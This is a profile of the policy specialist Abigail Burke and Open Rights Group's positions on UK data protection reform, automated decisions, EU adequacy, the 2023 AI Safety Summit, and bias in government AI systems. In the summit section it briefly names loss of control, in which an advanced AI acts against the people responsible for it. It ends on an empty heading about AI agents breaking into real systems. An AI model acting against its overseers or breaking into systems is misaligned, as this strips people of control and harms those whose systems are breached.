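# Abigail Burke: career and public views on data rights, automated decisions and online platforms

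## Burke's education, work at Open Rights Group and move to Public First

Abigail Burke, who also publishes as Abby Burke, is an American specialist in technology policy. From autumn 2022 until at least March 2024, Burke worked for Open Rights Group (ORG), a British organisation that campaigns for privacy and free speech online, and spoke for it on data protection, artificial intelligence (AI) and the regulation of online platforms. Burke's public positions on these subjects date from this job, so they are ORG's as much as Burke's own. Burke is now a Senior Policy Manager in the technology practice of Public First, a consultancy.

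### Georgia Tech, Washington and Oxford

Burke studied economics and international affairs at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta. Burke's first jobs were at the Carter Center, the Atlanta organisation founded by former president Jimmy Carter, first as an intern and then, after a promotion, as a full-time program assistant managing two interns, according to Georgia Tech's *Two Nunn School Students Honored with Ivan Allen Legacy Awards* (February 2020). The full-time post was in the Democracy Program, which supports democratic elections around the world and tries to widen political participation, especially among groups that have historically had little of it, according to The Carter Center's *Democracy*.

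In the summer of 2020 Burke worked in the office of John Lewis, the civil rights leader who represented Atlanta in Congress, on a stipend from a Georgia Tech fellowship. Half of the job was legislative. Burke wrote policy memos, attended hearings and researched subjects for the staff, including police reform, homelessness and online disinformation. The other half was answering the public, and Burke and two other interns handled hundreds of calls and emails a week. Black Lives Matter protests took place that summer, and Lewis died in the middle of it. In Georgia Tech's *EIA Major Abigail Burke Makes the Most of Federal Jackets Internship*, an interview from that November, Burke described learning the importance of combining protest and activism with policy and the political process. ORG works in much the same way, though at the time Burke hoped to work in American government.

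In November 2020 Burke was assistant manager of a polling place on the Georgia Tech campus, one of the first in the country run entirely by students. Burke also interned for a "voter education startup", which Georgia Tech's *Students Prepare to Reflect With Peers* mentions in May 2021 without naming it. This was almost certainly Branch Politics, which the Public First biography lists among Burke's former employers. Branch, founded by a Georgia Tech graduate, is a free, nonpartisan website that takes voters through the contests and candidates on their local ballot. Burke's last American job was an internship at the US State Department, planned for the final semester. Burke graduated in May 2021 and gave the student speech at one of the ceremonies.

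Most of these posts concerned democracy and voting more than technology. But in Green Templeton College's *Abby Burke*, a short introduction for fellow Oxford students, Burke described an undergraduate focus on internet policy, human rights and democracy. From September 2021 to August 2022, Burke took the MSc in Social Science of the Internet at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford. The degree applies social science theories and methods to the internet and its effects on society. Its students come from many disciplines, learn to conduct and evaluate empirical research, and write a thesis. Oxford Internet Institute's *Abby Burke*, the department's alumni profile, lists Burke's research interests as the intersection of politics, human rights and internet platforms. It includes no thesis title or publications.

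### What Open Rights Group does

ORG dates from 2005. According to Open Rights Group's *Who We Are*, none of its directors draws a salary, its members elect two of them, and a council of technologists, academics and activists advises it on policy. A legal panel of barristers and solicitors helps with its cases. Open Rights Group's *Report and Accounts* for the year to October 2023 gives a total of more than 43,000 members and supporters and 13 local groups, while an ORG publication from May 2023 puts the number of "active supporters" at just over 3,000. The larger figure presumably includes people who once signed a petition or joined a mailing list.

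Much of the work is ordinary campaigning. In October 2022 ORG launched "Hands Off Your Data" against the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (DPDI Bill), a Conservative plan to loosen data protection law, and over 750 people wrote to their members of parliament. ORG also writes briefings for legislators. Labour, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party members quoted its DPDI Bill briefing four times during the bill's first full debate in the House of Commons.

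ORG also uses coalition letters, the method that recurs most in Burke's record. It agrees a text with other organisations that have a stake in a proposal, then sends it to a minister with all their names on it. The signatories often come from outside the technology sector. Trade unions, healthcare campaigners and migrants' organisations were among the 26 signatories of a letter against the DPDI Bill in March 2023, and more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed a letter on the AI Safety Summit that autumn.

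ORG also goes to court. In 2023 it and the3million, which represents EU citizens in the UK, twice defeated the government over the "immigration exemption", which let the Home Office refuse migrants access to the data it held on them. In the second case the Court of Appeal gave ministers three months to fix the law, according to ORG's *End of Year Review 2023* (2023). The court rulings are the firmest of the results ORG claims for that year. Four quotations in a debate are evidence that legislators had read a briefing, but the government still pressed on with the bill.

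### Data protection, automated decisions and platform power

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. Britain's main statute is the UK GDPR, the version of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation that the country kept after Brexit and Parliament has since amended. Separate rules cover the police, as Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *UK data protection reform and the future of the European data protection* explains. The UK GDPR gives people rights against whoever holds their data. The best known is the subject access request, which lets anyone ask an organisation for the information it has on them. The politician Nigel Farage used one in 2023 to find out why the bank Coutts had closed his account. The law also places duties on organisations. For example, before using data in a way that carries a high risk for people, they must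 write a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the dangers and what they will do about them.

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make decisions about people with little or no human involvement, such as rejecting a job application or flagging a benefit claim as fraudulent. Article 22 of the UK GDPR, as it then stood, restricted such decisions when they were significant and no human took part. Big Brother Watch, another British civil liberties group, summarised this in its *Response to data law "reform" plans* (2022) as a right not to be subjected to purely automated decisions. Because the restriction covered only purely automated decisions, it did not apply when officials weighed a computer's score and then decided for themselves.

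The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was the data protection regulator throughout Burke's time at ORG. The ICO's *Behind the screens* (2022) describes it as the UK's independent regulator for data protection and information rights law, which includes the public's right to obtain documents from government. The ICO gives advice, investigates complaints and can issue fines. Government departments are among the largest holders of personal data, so the ICO also has to regulate the state that appoints its head. This is why ORG cares so much about the ICO's independence.

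"Platform power" is a looser term with no basis in statute. It refers to the control that a few large technology companies have over online speech, data and markets. ORG uses it more broadly. The chapter on "Big Tech and platform power" in its annual report for 2023 covers the DPDI Bill, AI regulation, online advertising and the trade in voters' data by political parties, so much of it concerns the conduct of governments and parties. Burke took an equally broad view in *The Data Grab Bill attacks our data rights*, an ORG blog post from March 2023, which described power over data as skewed towards "governments and corporations" and presented data protection law as a tool that individuals could use against both.

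### Burke's posts at Open Rights Group

Burke was writing for Open Rights Group (ORG) within two months of leaving Oxford. The earliest post under Burke's name on the ORG blog, from 18 October 2022, attacks the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. The next, from late November, criticises the Information Commissioner's Office for failing to protect football fans from the privacy risks of the apps Qatar introduced for the World Cup.

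Burke's job title at ORG changed several times in 2023. Burke was a policy manager in March and Policy Manager (Data Protection) by June, and still had that title on 11 July when speaking in a session on data protection and AI at the UK Internet Governance Forum (UK IGF), an annual meeting on how the internet is run. The biography in UK IGF's *Meet our Speakers* (2023) has "policy analyst" just below that title, perhaps left over from an earlier text. Burke was Policy Manager for Data Rights and Privacy in October and Programme Manager by December. The date of the last change is unclear because ORG's review of the year used the newest title even for remarks Burke had made in the spring. ORG had at least two other programme managers in 2023, one of them working on migrants' rights, so the title did not mean head of a department.

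None of these titles contains the words "platform power". James Baker, ORG's campaigns manager in 2023, held a post with that name by 2025, and ORG called Baker its Big Tech Programme Manager in a February 2026 press release. Burke's remit did broaden. According to the Public First biography, the ORG role covered free expression as well as privacy and involved politicians, companies and campaign groups in the UK, the US and the EU.

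Burke's most prominent work on the regulator came in May 2023, when ORG published *Data privacy and the Information Commissioner’s Office during a crisis*, a report on the COVID-19 pandemic. ORG accused the ICO of acting as a "critical friend" to the government when it should have enforced the law. As a result, ORG said, officials wrote impact assessments late or not at all and kept data for too long, and private companies became involved in public health work without proper safeguards. Burke, the report's spokesperson, acknowledged in ORG's press release, *ORG report finds that ICO failed to hold the government to account*, that the pandemic had created unusual difficulties for the government, but said these did not excuse its disregard for privacy or the ICO's toleration of it. Burke also chaired the online launch on 6 June, announced in ORG's *Report Launch*, and later warned that the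 effects persisted in the sharing of public health data with companies such as Palantir, an American data analysis firm.

On 25 May, a spokesperson said in ICO's *Statement in response to the Open Rights Group’s report* (2023) that the regulator did not share ORG's views. The spokesperson said its priority in the pandemic had been to make sure organisations understood how data protection law could help them act in an emergency, so it had set up a task force and published advice quickly. That is a reasonable first step for a regulator in a crisis, but it does not answer ORG's complaint, because the ICO could have given prompt advice and still let breaches pass. The statement also does not address the missing assessments or the private contractors. The two sides disagree partly about what a regulator is for, and this question became more pressing for ORG because the DPDI Bill would have given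 ministers more say over the ICO.

A smaller case concerned smart meters, which send a household's energy readings to its supplier. On 1 October 2022 the government quietly announced that it would collect data from them to check how its scheme for reducing energy bills was working. Detailed readings can reveal when people are at home and which appliances they use, and the government wanted to keep the data for up to ten years. ORG wrote to ministers in December, considered the reply inadequate, and kept asking. In April 2023 the government cut the collection back to monthly figures. Burke described the case on ORG's blog on 11 July, under a title announcing that the government had reversed course. But in August officials amended the guidance again to provide for collection more often than monthly. ORG recorded the setback in its annual report.

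### The move to Public First

The last dated ORG work under Burke's name is a blog post of 4 March 2024 on Ofcom's consultation about illegal content online. The ORG blog continues to November 2026 with no later post by Burke. Burke therefore very likely left after March 2024, but neither employer has published a date for the move, and the Public First biography is undated.

Public First is a British consultancy that carries out policy research and opinion polling for clients. Its work differs from that of ORG, a campaign group whose staff argue publicly for its positions. Because a consultancy studies questions that clients pay it to answer, readers cannot infer an individual employee's views from its reports. The firm's biography of Burke covers Burke's earlier career and degrees, and mentions that Burke was the youngest speaker at the UK Internet Governance Forum in 2023. It does not list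 any projects or publications at the firm, or indicate whether Burke still holds the views of the ORG years.

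## The case against weakening data rights and limits on automated decisions

Burke attacked the DPDI Bill in a first post for ORG and returned to the subject repeatedly in spring 2023. Ministers had introduced the bill in July 2022 and published a revised version on 8 March 2023, according to Big Brother Watch's *Briefing on the Data Protection and Digital Information 2.0 Bill* (2023). It fell just before the 2024 general election. The Labour government then revived much of it in the milder Data (Use and Access) Act, which received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025. Because the original bill never passed, Burke's warnings can be tested only against the effects of that Act.

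### Burke's argument against the DPDI Bill

On 7 March 2023, the day before the revised bill appeared, Open Rights Group (ORG) and 25 other organisations wrote to Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, asking the government to scrap the bill and start again. Burke explained the letter the same day in a post on ORG's blog. The post was originally titled "The Data Discrimination Bill attacks our data protection rights", as ORG's *Stop Data Discrimination* shows. ORG later replaced "Data Discrimination" in the title with "Data Grab".

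The post listed five objections. Organisations would no longer have to consult the people affected when they assessed a high-risk use of data, and they could more easily refuse requests from people who wanted to see their own data. The other three objections concerned ministers, who would gain powers to

- create new legal grounds for using data, and new exemptions from "purpose limitation", the rule that restricts the reuse of data for a purpose other than the original one;
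- issue instructions to the ICO;
- approve transfers of data to countries where people have few enforceable rights.

These objections are connected. Someone who suspects unfair treatment has to find out what an organisation knows, then challenge what it did, and may then need a regulator willing to act. The bill made several of these steps harder. It also gave ministers more influence over the regulator, including when the complaint was about a government department. Burke had already called the bill a "power grab by the government" in Open Rights Group's *26 civil society groups call on government*. In Open Rights Group's *Revised Data Grab Bill an even greater threat to privacy*, Burke described the new version as an attempt "to take power from citizens and give it to government", and added that businesses would gain too.

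Burke also said that the changes would hurt vulnerable and marginalised people most. In support, the letter, which Rights and Security International (2023) published in full, cited ORG's finding from its work with heavily policed communities that the authorities collected and kept data about minorities on very subjective grounds. Public Law Project (2023), a legal charity that also signed the letter, told Parliament's human rights committee that the bill required organisations to record less about the risks of their systems, and that people cannot easily prove discrimination by a system they know little about.

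Burke's own statements omit two parts of the campaign's case. The blog post does not mention automated decisions, although the letter does. The warning that the bill endangered the UK's data agreement with the EU comes from ORG's text around Burke's quotations. The closest Burke came to this warning was calling for a law that "aligns with our biggest markets".

Open Rights Group (ORG) made the fuller case in *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (2023), its written evidence to the committee of MPs examining the bill. The document names no individual author, and there appears to be no committee evidence in Burke's own name. Mariano delli Santi, a colleague who had been writing about the reforms since 2021, did much of ORG's detailed legal work on them.

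That July, Burke was on a UK Internet Governance Forum panel about how AI magnifies companies' ability to use personal information intrusively. Lord Allan, a former policy director at Facebook, chaired it (UK IGF, 2023). The forum posted a recording, but there appears to be no written account of Burke's remarks. A report in *Empowering All People* by a fellow panellist, Osborn (2023), covers only Osborn's own contribution, on the difficulty of protecting personal data while ensuring that AI systems are unbiased.

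### What happens when software refuses a benefit claim

Article 22 restricted purely automated decisions that had legal effects or affected people to a similar degree. Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces the old text, which had three exceptions. An organisation could automate such a decision if this was necessary for a contract with the person, if domestic law required or authorised it and provided safeguards, or if the person explicitly consented. Stricter conditions applied to "special category" data, such as information about health, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation.

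If software alone refused someone's claim for unemployment benefit, without using any special category data, Article 22 applied because the refusal had a legal effect. But section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. This probably brought the refusal within the second exception. If so, the Data Protection Act 2018 required the department to tell the claimant in writing that software had made the decision. The claimant then had a month to ask for reconsideration or for a new decision involving a human.

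The example was hypothetical for most of this period. In 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions did not make benefit decisions solely by automated means, according to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE.

The DPDI Bill would have replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Unless it used special category data, the department could then have automated the refusal without needing an exception, as long as it provided safeguards. ORG objected that people would face automated decisions against their will, and that ministers could exempt some decisions from the safeguards.

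The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made essentially the same switch. Since 5 February 2026, the department has had to give the claimant information about the decision and a way to comment on it, contest it and get human intervention. The Act omits the old one-month window for requesting a review. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* regulations keep the old safeguards for refusals made before that date.

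The law has changed less for this claimant than the campaign suggests. Software could probably have refused the claim lawfully before the change, and the claimant could already ask for a human to intervene, as they still can. A disability claim would involve health data, so the stricter conditions would still apply, but the department could meet them if the law authorised the decision and there was a substantial public interest.

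The change matters more for private companies. No statute authorises an employer to reject job applicants by software, so an employer previously had to show that automation was necessary for entering into a contract, or obtain explicit consent. Now it can automate these rejections if it provides the safeguards and doesn't use special category data. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes this as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

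ORG's worry about ministers is also still partly justified. Under the Act, ministers may strengthen the safeguards by regulation but may not amend the article that contains them. However, they may declare that certain kinds of decision count as having "meaningful human involvement". The law then no longer treats those decisions as solely automated, so the safeguards do not apply to them. Both Houses of Parliament must approve such regulations but cannot amend them.

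### The threshold for refusing data requests

The right to see their own data often lets people discover that software has assessed them. Under the UK GDPR, an organisation could refuse or charge for a request that was "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The DPDI Bill would have changed this to "vexatious or excessive", which is similar to the test in freedom of information law.

ORG argued in its evidence that organisations would start asking people to justify their requests, and would treat embarrassing requests as vexatious. Its best example was gig economy drivers, who can use a request to find out why an app has accused them of fraud or cut their pay. ORG said that Uber had given such drivers circular answers. A driver who gets a circular answer has to ask again, and under the bill that repetition could have become a reason to refuse. The danger is real but not entirely new, because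 the existing test already allowed organisations to refuse excessively repetitive requests.

Opposition politicians shared the concern. In the Commons debate, a Labour speaker asked what would stop organisations from "deciding that any request they dislike is vexatious", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill Debate*. The speaker accepted that organisations should be able to focus on requests made in good faith.

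Labour left the "vexatious" test out of its own Act. The Act instead requires an organisation to make only "reasonable and proportionate" searches for a person's data, a rule that has applied since 19 June 2025. British courts had already developed this limit, so it may not change much in practice. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, still wants Britain to interpret it narrowly. Its *Opinion 26/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025) points out that EU law contains no such general limit.

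### The case for reform

Supporters of the bill thought the existing law was unclear and expensive to follow. Organisations of all sizes told the government that uncertainty held them back from using data in new ways, and small firms struggled with the cost of compliance. Article 22, for example, was worded as a right, but regulators treated it as a ban, and it did not specify how much a human had to do before a decision stopped being "solely" automated. The new articles require the human involvement to be meaningful, a clarification the EDPB welcomed. This requirement should make it harder for an organisation to escape the rules by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

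There is also a good argument that safeguards matter more than a ban. If a computer wrongly refuses someone's claim, they need to know about it and to reach a person who can correct it. The new law requires both. It also lets organisations automate routine decisions that nobody would dispute, which may mean faster answers for most applicants.

The UK government (2023) estimated the benefits of the revised bill at about £5.9 billion, with a range of £3.3 billion to £9.8 billion. The total includes savings on compliance, but the bill also covered digital identity and schemes for sharing customer data between companies, and the government did not put a price on all the costs. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the value of the clauses that ORG opposed.

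techUK, the technology industry's trade association, and John Edwards, then the Information Commissioner, both welcomed the revised bill in March 2023. Edwards thought that the ICO would remain an impartial regulator under it, which counts against Burke's claim that the bill politicised the office. However, techUK was itself among the organisations with concerns about the regulator's independence, according to the Labour speaker in the Commons debate.

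The main weakness in the case for reform is that the safeguards apply after the decision, and most of them depend on the person who lost out. A claimant has to read and understand the notice, then ask for a human review. People who are ill, speak little English or fear the authorities are less likely to do so. A ban protects them even if they do nothing. This is the best reason to take Burke's warning about marginalised people seriously, even if the new safeguards work as intended.

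### Which clauses survived

Labour dropped several of the proposals that Burke and ORG had attacked, but kept the change to automated decisions.

| DPDI Bill proposal | Outcome in the 2025 Act |
|---|---|
| Lighter impact assessments, with no duty to consult the people affected | Dropped |
| Refusal of "vexatious" data requests | Dropped |
| Ministers' power to set priorities for the ICO and approve its codes of practice | Dropped |
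| Ministers' power to add grounds for using and reusing data | Kept |
| A looser test for sending data abroad | Kept |
| Replacement of Article 22 with safeguards | Kept |

Three of the five objections in Burke's post therefore no longer apply, at least in their original form. It is hard to know how much credit the campaign deserves, because the election ended the DPDI Bill and Labour had its own doubts about the clauses on data requests and the regulator. ORG was not satisfied with the result. *Briefing* (delli Santi, 2025) uses the word "still" in headings about the new bill's removal of protections. ORG also asked Parliament to extend Article 22 to partly automated decisions, but the Act does not do this.

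Burke's prediction about power has proved partly right. One of the new grounds for using data lets an organisation choose to give personal information to a public authority that asks for it. The organisation must check that the information matches the request, but it can rely on the authority's statement that the data is needed. The EDPB warned that police and security services should not use this ground to get around the legal limits on their powers to demand data. Its concern is close to Burke's complaint that government departments would be able to collect and reuse data in new ways. However, the Act has also benefited individuals by requiring organisations, since 19 June 2026, to provide a way to complain about their use of data and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days.

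Nobody can yet say whether marginalised people have suffered most, because the rules on automated decisions are less than a year old and the ICO began consulting on its guidance only in March 2026. The stricter conditions for special category data should protect some of the groups in the letter, including patients and ethnic minorities. But nationality, immigration status and poverty are not special categories, so many migrants and benefit claimants have only the general safeguards. The police rules have changed in a similar way. A force can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation if a human reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, which leaves suspects more dependent on the police to correct police mistakes.

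### The dispute over EU adequacy

An EU adequacy decision is the European Commission's finding that a country protects personal data well enough to receive it freely from the EU. Without one, British companies would have to use alternatives such as standard contractual clauses, ready-made terms in which the recipient promises to protect the data. ORG warned in March 2023 that the DPDI Bill put the UK's adequacy decision at risk, and that losing it would cost £1 billion to £1.6 billion "in legal fees alone".

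The estimate comes from *The cost of data inadequacy*, which the New Economics Foundation published in November 2020, before the UK had an adequacy decision and before the DPDI Bill existed. The think tank multiplied an estimated compliance cost per company, from £3,000 for a micro business to £162,790 for a large one, by the number of companies likely to be affected. The estimate covers compliance costs in general, so ORG was wrong to call them legal fees alone. Another paragraph of ORG's evidence to Parliament cites the same report but gives the figure as £1.9 billion.

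The New Economics Foundation considered its £1.6 billion estimate conservative, and did not model lost trade and investment. The estimate is far less than the £5.9 billion in benefits that the government expected from the bill. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but the economic case against the bill depended on those wider losses being large.

The 2021 adequacy decisions were due to expire in June 2025. The Commission extended them by six months to assess the new British law, and in July it proposed a longer renewal. Open Rights Group (2025) objected, partly because regulations from 2023 had removed British law's references to a general right to data protection. The EDPB welcomed the continuing alignment between British and EU law, but asked the Commission to watch ministers' new powers over automated decisions, the restructuring of the ICO and the looser test for sending data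 abroad.

On 19 December 2025 the Commission renewed the adequacy decisions until 27 December 2031 after concluding that British safeguards remained "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, according to its *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (2025). The loss of adequacy that ORG feared has not happened, even though the change to Article 22 went ahead.

The original warning may still have been right. The EDPB welcomed the dropping of the DPDI clause that would have made the ICO consider ministers' opinions, and it treats a regulator's independence as essential to adequacy. The DPDI Bill would have faced a harder adequacy review, though it might still have passed that review. The Commission and the EDPB will review the arrangement after four years, by which time ministers may have used the powers the Act gave them.

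## The case that the 2023 AI Safety Summit neglected present harms

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It wanted governments and companies to discuss the dangers of "frontier AI", its term for the most capable general-purpose models. On 30 October, ORG and two partners called the summit "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. Burke spoke for ORG on the letter and was its press contact.

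### The open letter to Rishi Sunak

ORG's partners were the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions, and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have more say over data and AI. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed, according to Cantwell-Corn in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. They included Amnesty International, Liberty and the main American and European union federations. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* lists signatories who had advised the government, including Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the UK's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who had been interim chair of another official advisory board.

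The signatories complained that the summit had marginalised the people most affected by AI and focused on speculation about remote "existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival. As examples of present harms, they cited workers fired by an algorithm, borrowers unfairly profiled because of their postcode, and people under biometric surveillance. They wanted the people most exposed to these harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work that followed. They did not propose a law or a new regulator, or ask Sunak to drop frontier AI from the agenda.

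In the full text, which the TUC published, they also argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

Burke's own statement was sharper. It accused the government of having "bungled" a chance to lead the world on AI, and made three claims:

- the summit's agenda concentrated on "future, apocalyptic risks";
- British public bodies were already using AI and automated decision-making in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale";
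- by excluding critics and people who had experienced harm, the government had let businesses that profit from AI set the country's agenda.

"Apocalyptic" was Burke's word, although Computer Weekly attributed it to the letter.

### Why the organisers kept the agenda narrow

The organisers agreed that the agenda was narrow but defended it. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, they prioritised the risks of misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to plan a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control, in which an advanced system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. They accepted that bias, misinformation and mass automation were risks too, but thought that existing work at the OECD, the G7, the Council of Europe and in Whitehall was the best way to address them.

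Burke was therefore right about the summit's emphasis, but "apocalyptic" describes only part of it. An AI-assisted cyberattack could be serious without being apocalyptic, and it was not a remote prospect in 2023. The government's technology department (DSIT) also covered social harms in its discussion paper for the summit, alongside misuse and loss of control. At the summit, participants wanted current harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as risks at the frontier, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

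Sunak justified the focus by the severity of the risk. In a speech before the summit, he said existential risk was not something people needed to be "losing sleep over right now", but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it materialised.

Researchers who worry about advanced AI also argue that governments should prepare early, because some harms from more powerful systems may be impossible to undo. A department that finds bias in a benefits model can retrain it and compensate the people it harmed. But a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot withdraw it after discovering a dangerous capability, as participants noted in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries, 1 November* (2023). Developers also struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do. If governments wait for proof of danger, they may have no tests,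 trained staff or international agreements when they need them. This argument holds even if catastrophe is unlikely, provided the chance is real and preparation is slow. However, it does not justify excluding trade unions from the discussion.

The summit produced more than its critics expected. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they expressed shared concern about frontier AI and committed to cooperate on it. Governments also backed an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Some governments and leading developers agreed that states should test new models before release. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to do this testing.

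The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, called the summit's result "a major diplomatic achievement", partly because China and large developing countries had taken part. Carnegie was one of the guests, but CSIS, another think tank, was similarly positive, describing the event in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* as a substantive contribution to global AI governance. The main weakness was that the companies' commitments were voluntary, and several participants said that governments would eventually have to put such commitments into law.

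### Who was in the room

The guest list, which the UK government published the day before the summit, contained 46 organisations from academia and civil society and 40 from industry. Half of the industry group had headquarters in the US, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The list did not include ORG, Connected by Data or any trade union. It did include some critics, among them the AI Now Institute and Mozilla, which had both signed the open letter, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Burke's complaint about missing voices was therefore fair with regard to unions, but less fair to the organisers, who had invited these critics.

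Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's representatives for the summit, said that the venue was small and that company places would go to those "building the most powerful models". He presented this as a way to scrutinise them, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). Scrutiny is a good reason to invite OpenAI or Google DeepMind, since a government has to talk to a company to arrange tests of its models. It does not explain why Sony and techUK, a trade association, had places when the TUC did not.

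A guest list is also weak evidence of who set the agenda. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* notes that the official term "frontier AI" resembled the name of the industry's Frontier Model Forum, and reports that 11 organisations at the summit published a letter criticising its focus on future risks. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University warned there against "capture by companies", in which businesses gain enough influence over regulation to make it serve their interests.

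These criticisms show that Burke's concern had support at the summit, but not that companies chose the topics. The voluntary commitments suited companies, but Sunak had his own reasons for avoiding early regulation, which he said might stifle innovation. Companies clearly had better access than workers did, but Burke's stronger claim, that companies set the UK's agenda, remains unproven.

### Error and bias in the benefits system

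Burke's claim about public bodies is easier to test, and at least one case was already well known. In August 2020 the Home Office stopped using a tool that graded visa applicants red, amber or green, partly by nationality, after campaigners challenged it in court.

The best-documented system belongs to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover the wait for their first payment. Since 2021 DWP has used a machine learning model to score these requests for fraud risk. Officials review the requests it flags as high risk and decide whether to pay. The model profiled around a million people in one year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*.

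DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how the model treated different groups in the year to March 2025. DWP counts a flag as correct if an official then refused the request.

| Group | Comparison group | Relative likelihood of a flag | Relative likelihood that a flag was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
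| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Reported an illness | Did not report an illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The clearest sign of a fault is that the model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, even though its flags for the older group were much less likely to be correct.

The nationality figures are harder to interpret. Officials refused flagged requests from foreign and British claimants at about the same rate, so a flag was roughly as reliable for either group. But the model flagged foreign claimants much more often, so they received more than twice as many mistaken flags in proportion to their numbers. The model flagged claimants who reported an illness much less often than those who did not, so the pattern does not always disadvantage vulnerable people.

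DWP concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for some age groups and promised to retrain it, but still considered it fair enough to keep using. Officials make the final decision without knowing whether the model flagged a request, so the old Article 22 did not cover these refusals. The median delay for flagged requests that officials approve is one day.

The system's benefits also look small. The model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, through about 7,000 refusals, according to *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs from the department's top official. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that DWP, when asked, did not clarify whether these savings exceeded the model's cost.

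The strongest evidence in DWP's favour comes from the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain. After seeing classified information, it concluded in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor or put EU citizens at increased risk of disadvantage. This does not refute the figure of 2.27, which covers all foreign nationals. A model can also flag one nationality more often without data on anyone's nationality, if it uses other information that differs between groups.

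Most of this evidence appeared soon after Burke's statement. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes a DWP analysis from February 2024 that found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

### AI in asylum cases

The Home Office now uses two tools based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in asylum casework. One summarises applicants' interviews, and the other finds and summarises official information about the countries they have left. In pilots in 2024, the first tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case and the second saved 37, with no apparent effect on the quality of decisions, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

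However, specialists checked every interview summary before the pilot used it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The reassuring result on quality therefore applies only to summaries that passed this check. According to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing led by ORG's Sara Alsherif, caseworkers now have no duty to compare the summaries with the original transcripts. The Home Office also does not tell applicants that it uses AI in their cases. A caseworker could therefore miss an omission that the applicant has no chance to correct.

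Alsherif and Deen also report that 23% of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the tools' outputs. But that figure covers only the interview summaries and comes from a pilot survey with 26 responses, so it represents about six people.

In March 2026 ORG published a legal opinion it had commissioned from three barristers, who thought the failure to inform applicants was "likely to be unlawful", according to Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*. The minister responsible, Norris (2026), said in *Asylum*, a reply to a parliamentary question, that caseworkers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim. That is an important limit, but a summary can still influence which facts a caseworker notices.

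Outsiders have little way to settle the matter. The Home Office says it has completed equality assessments for both tools, but it has not published them. It also refused a request for information about how it evaluated the pilots, and the regulator, the ICO, upheld the refusal in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026).

These tools are not evidence about 2023, because the Home Office did not fully introduce them until July 2025 and April 2026. Their introduction does suggest that the practices Burke criticised have spread. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), ORG's broadest report on the subject, counts more than 1,500 public-sector AI contracts worth a reported £3.35 billion. That number indicates widespread use, though some of the contracts may be for harmless purposes.

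The DWP model alone is enough to support Burke's phrase "massive scale" if it meant that very large numbers of people pass through systems with known flaws. If it meant that very large numbers have suffered serious harm, the evidence falls well short. DWP's assessment gives ratios rather than a count of people wrongly flagged, and the Home Office has published no error rate for its asylum tools in everyday use.

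### AI agents that broke into real systems

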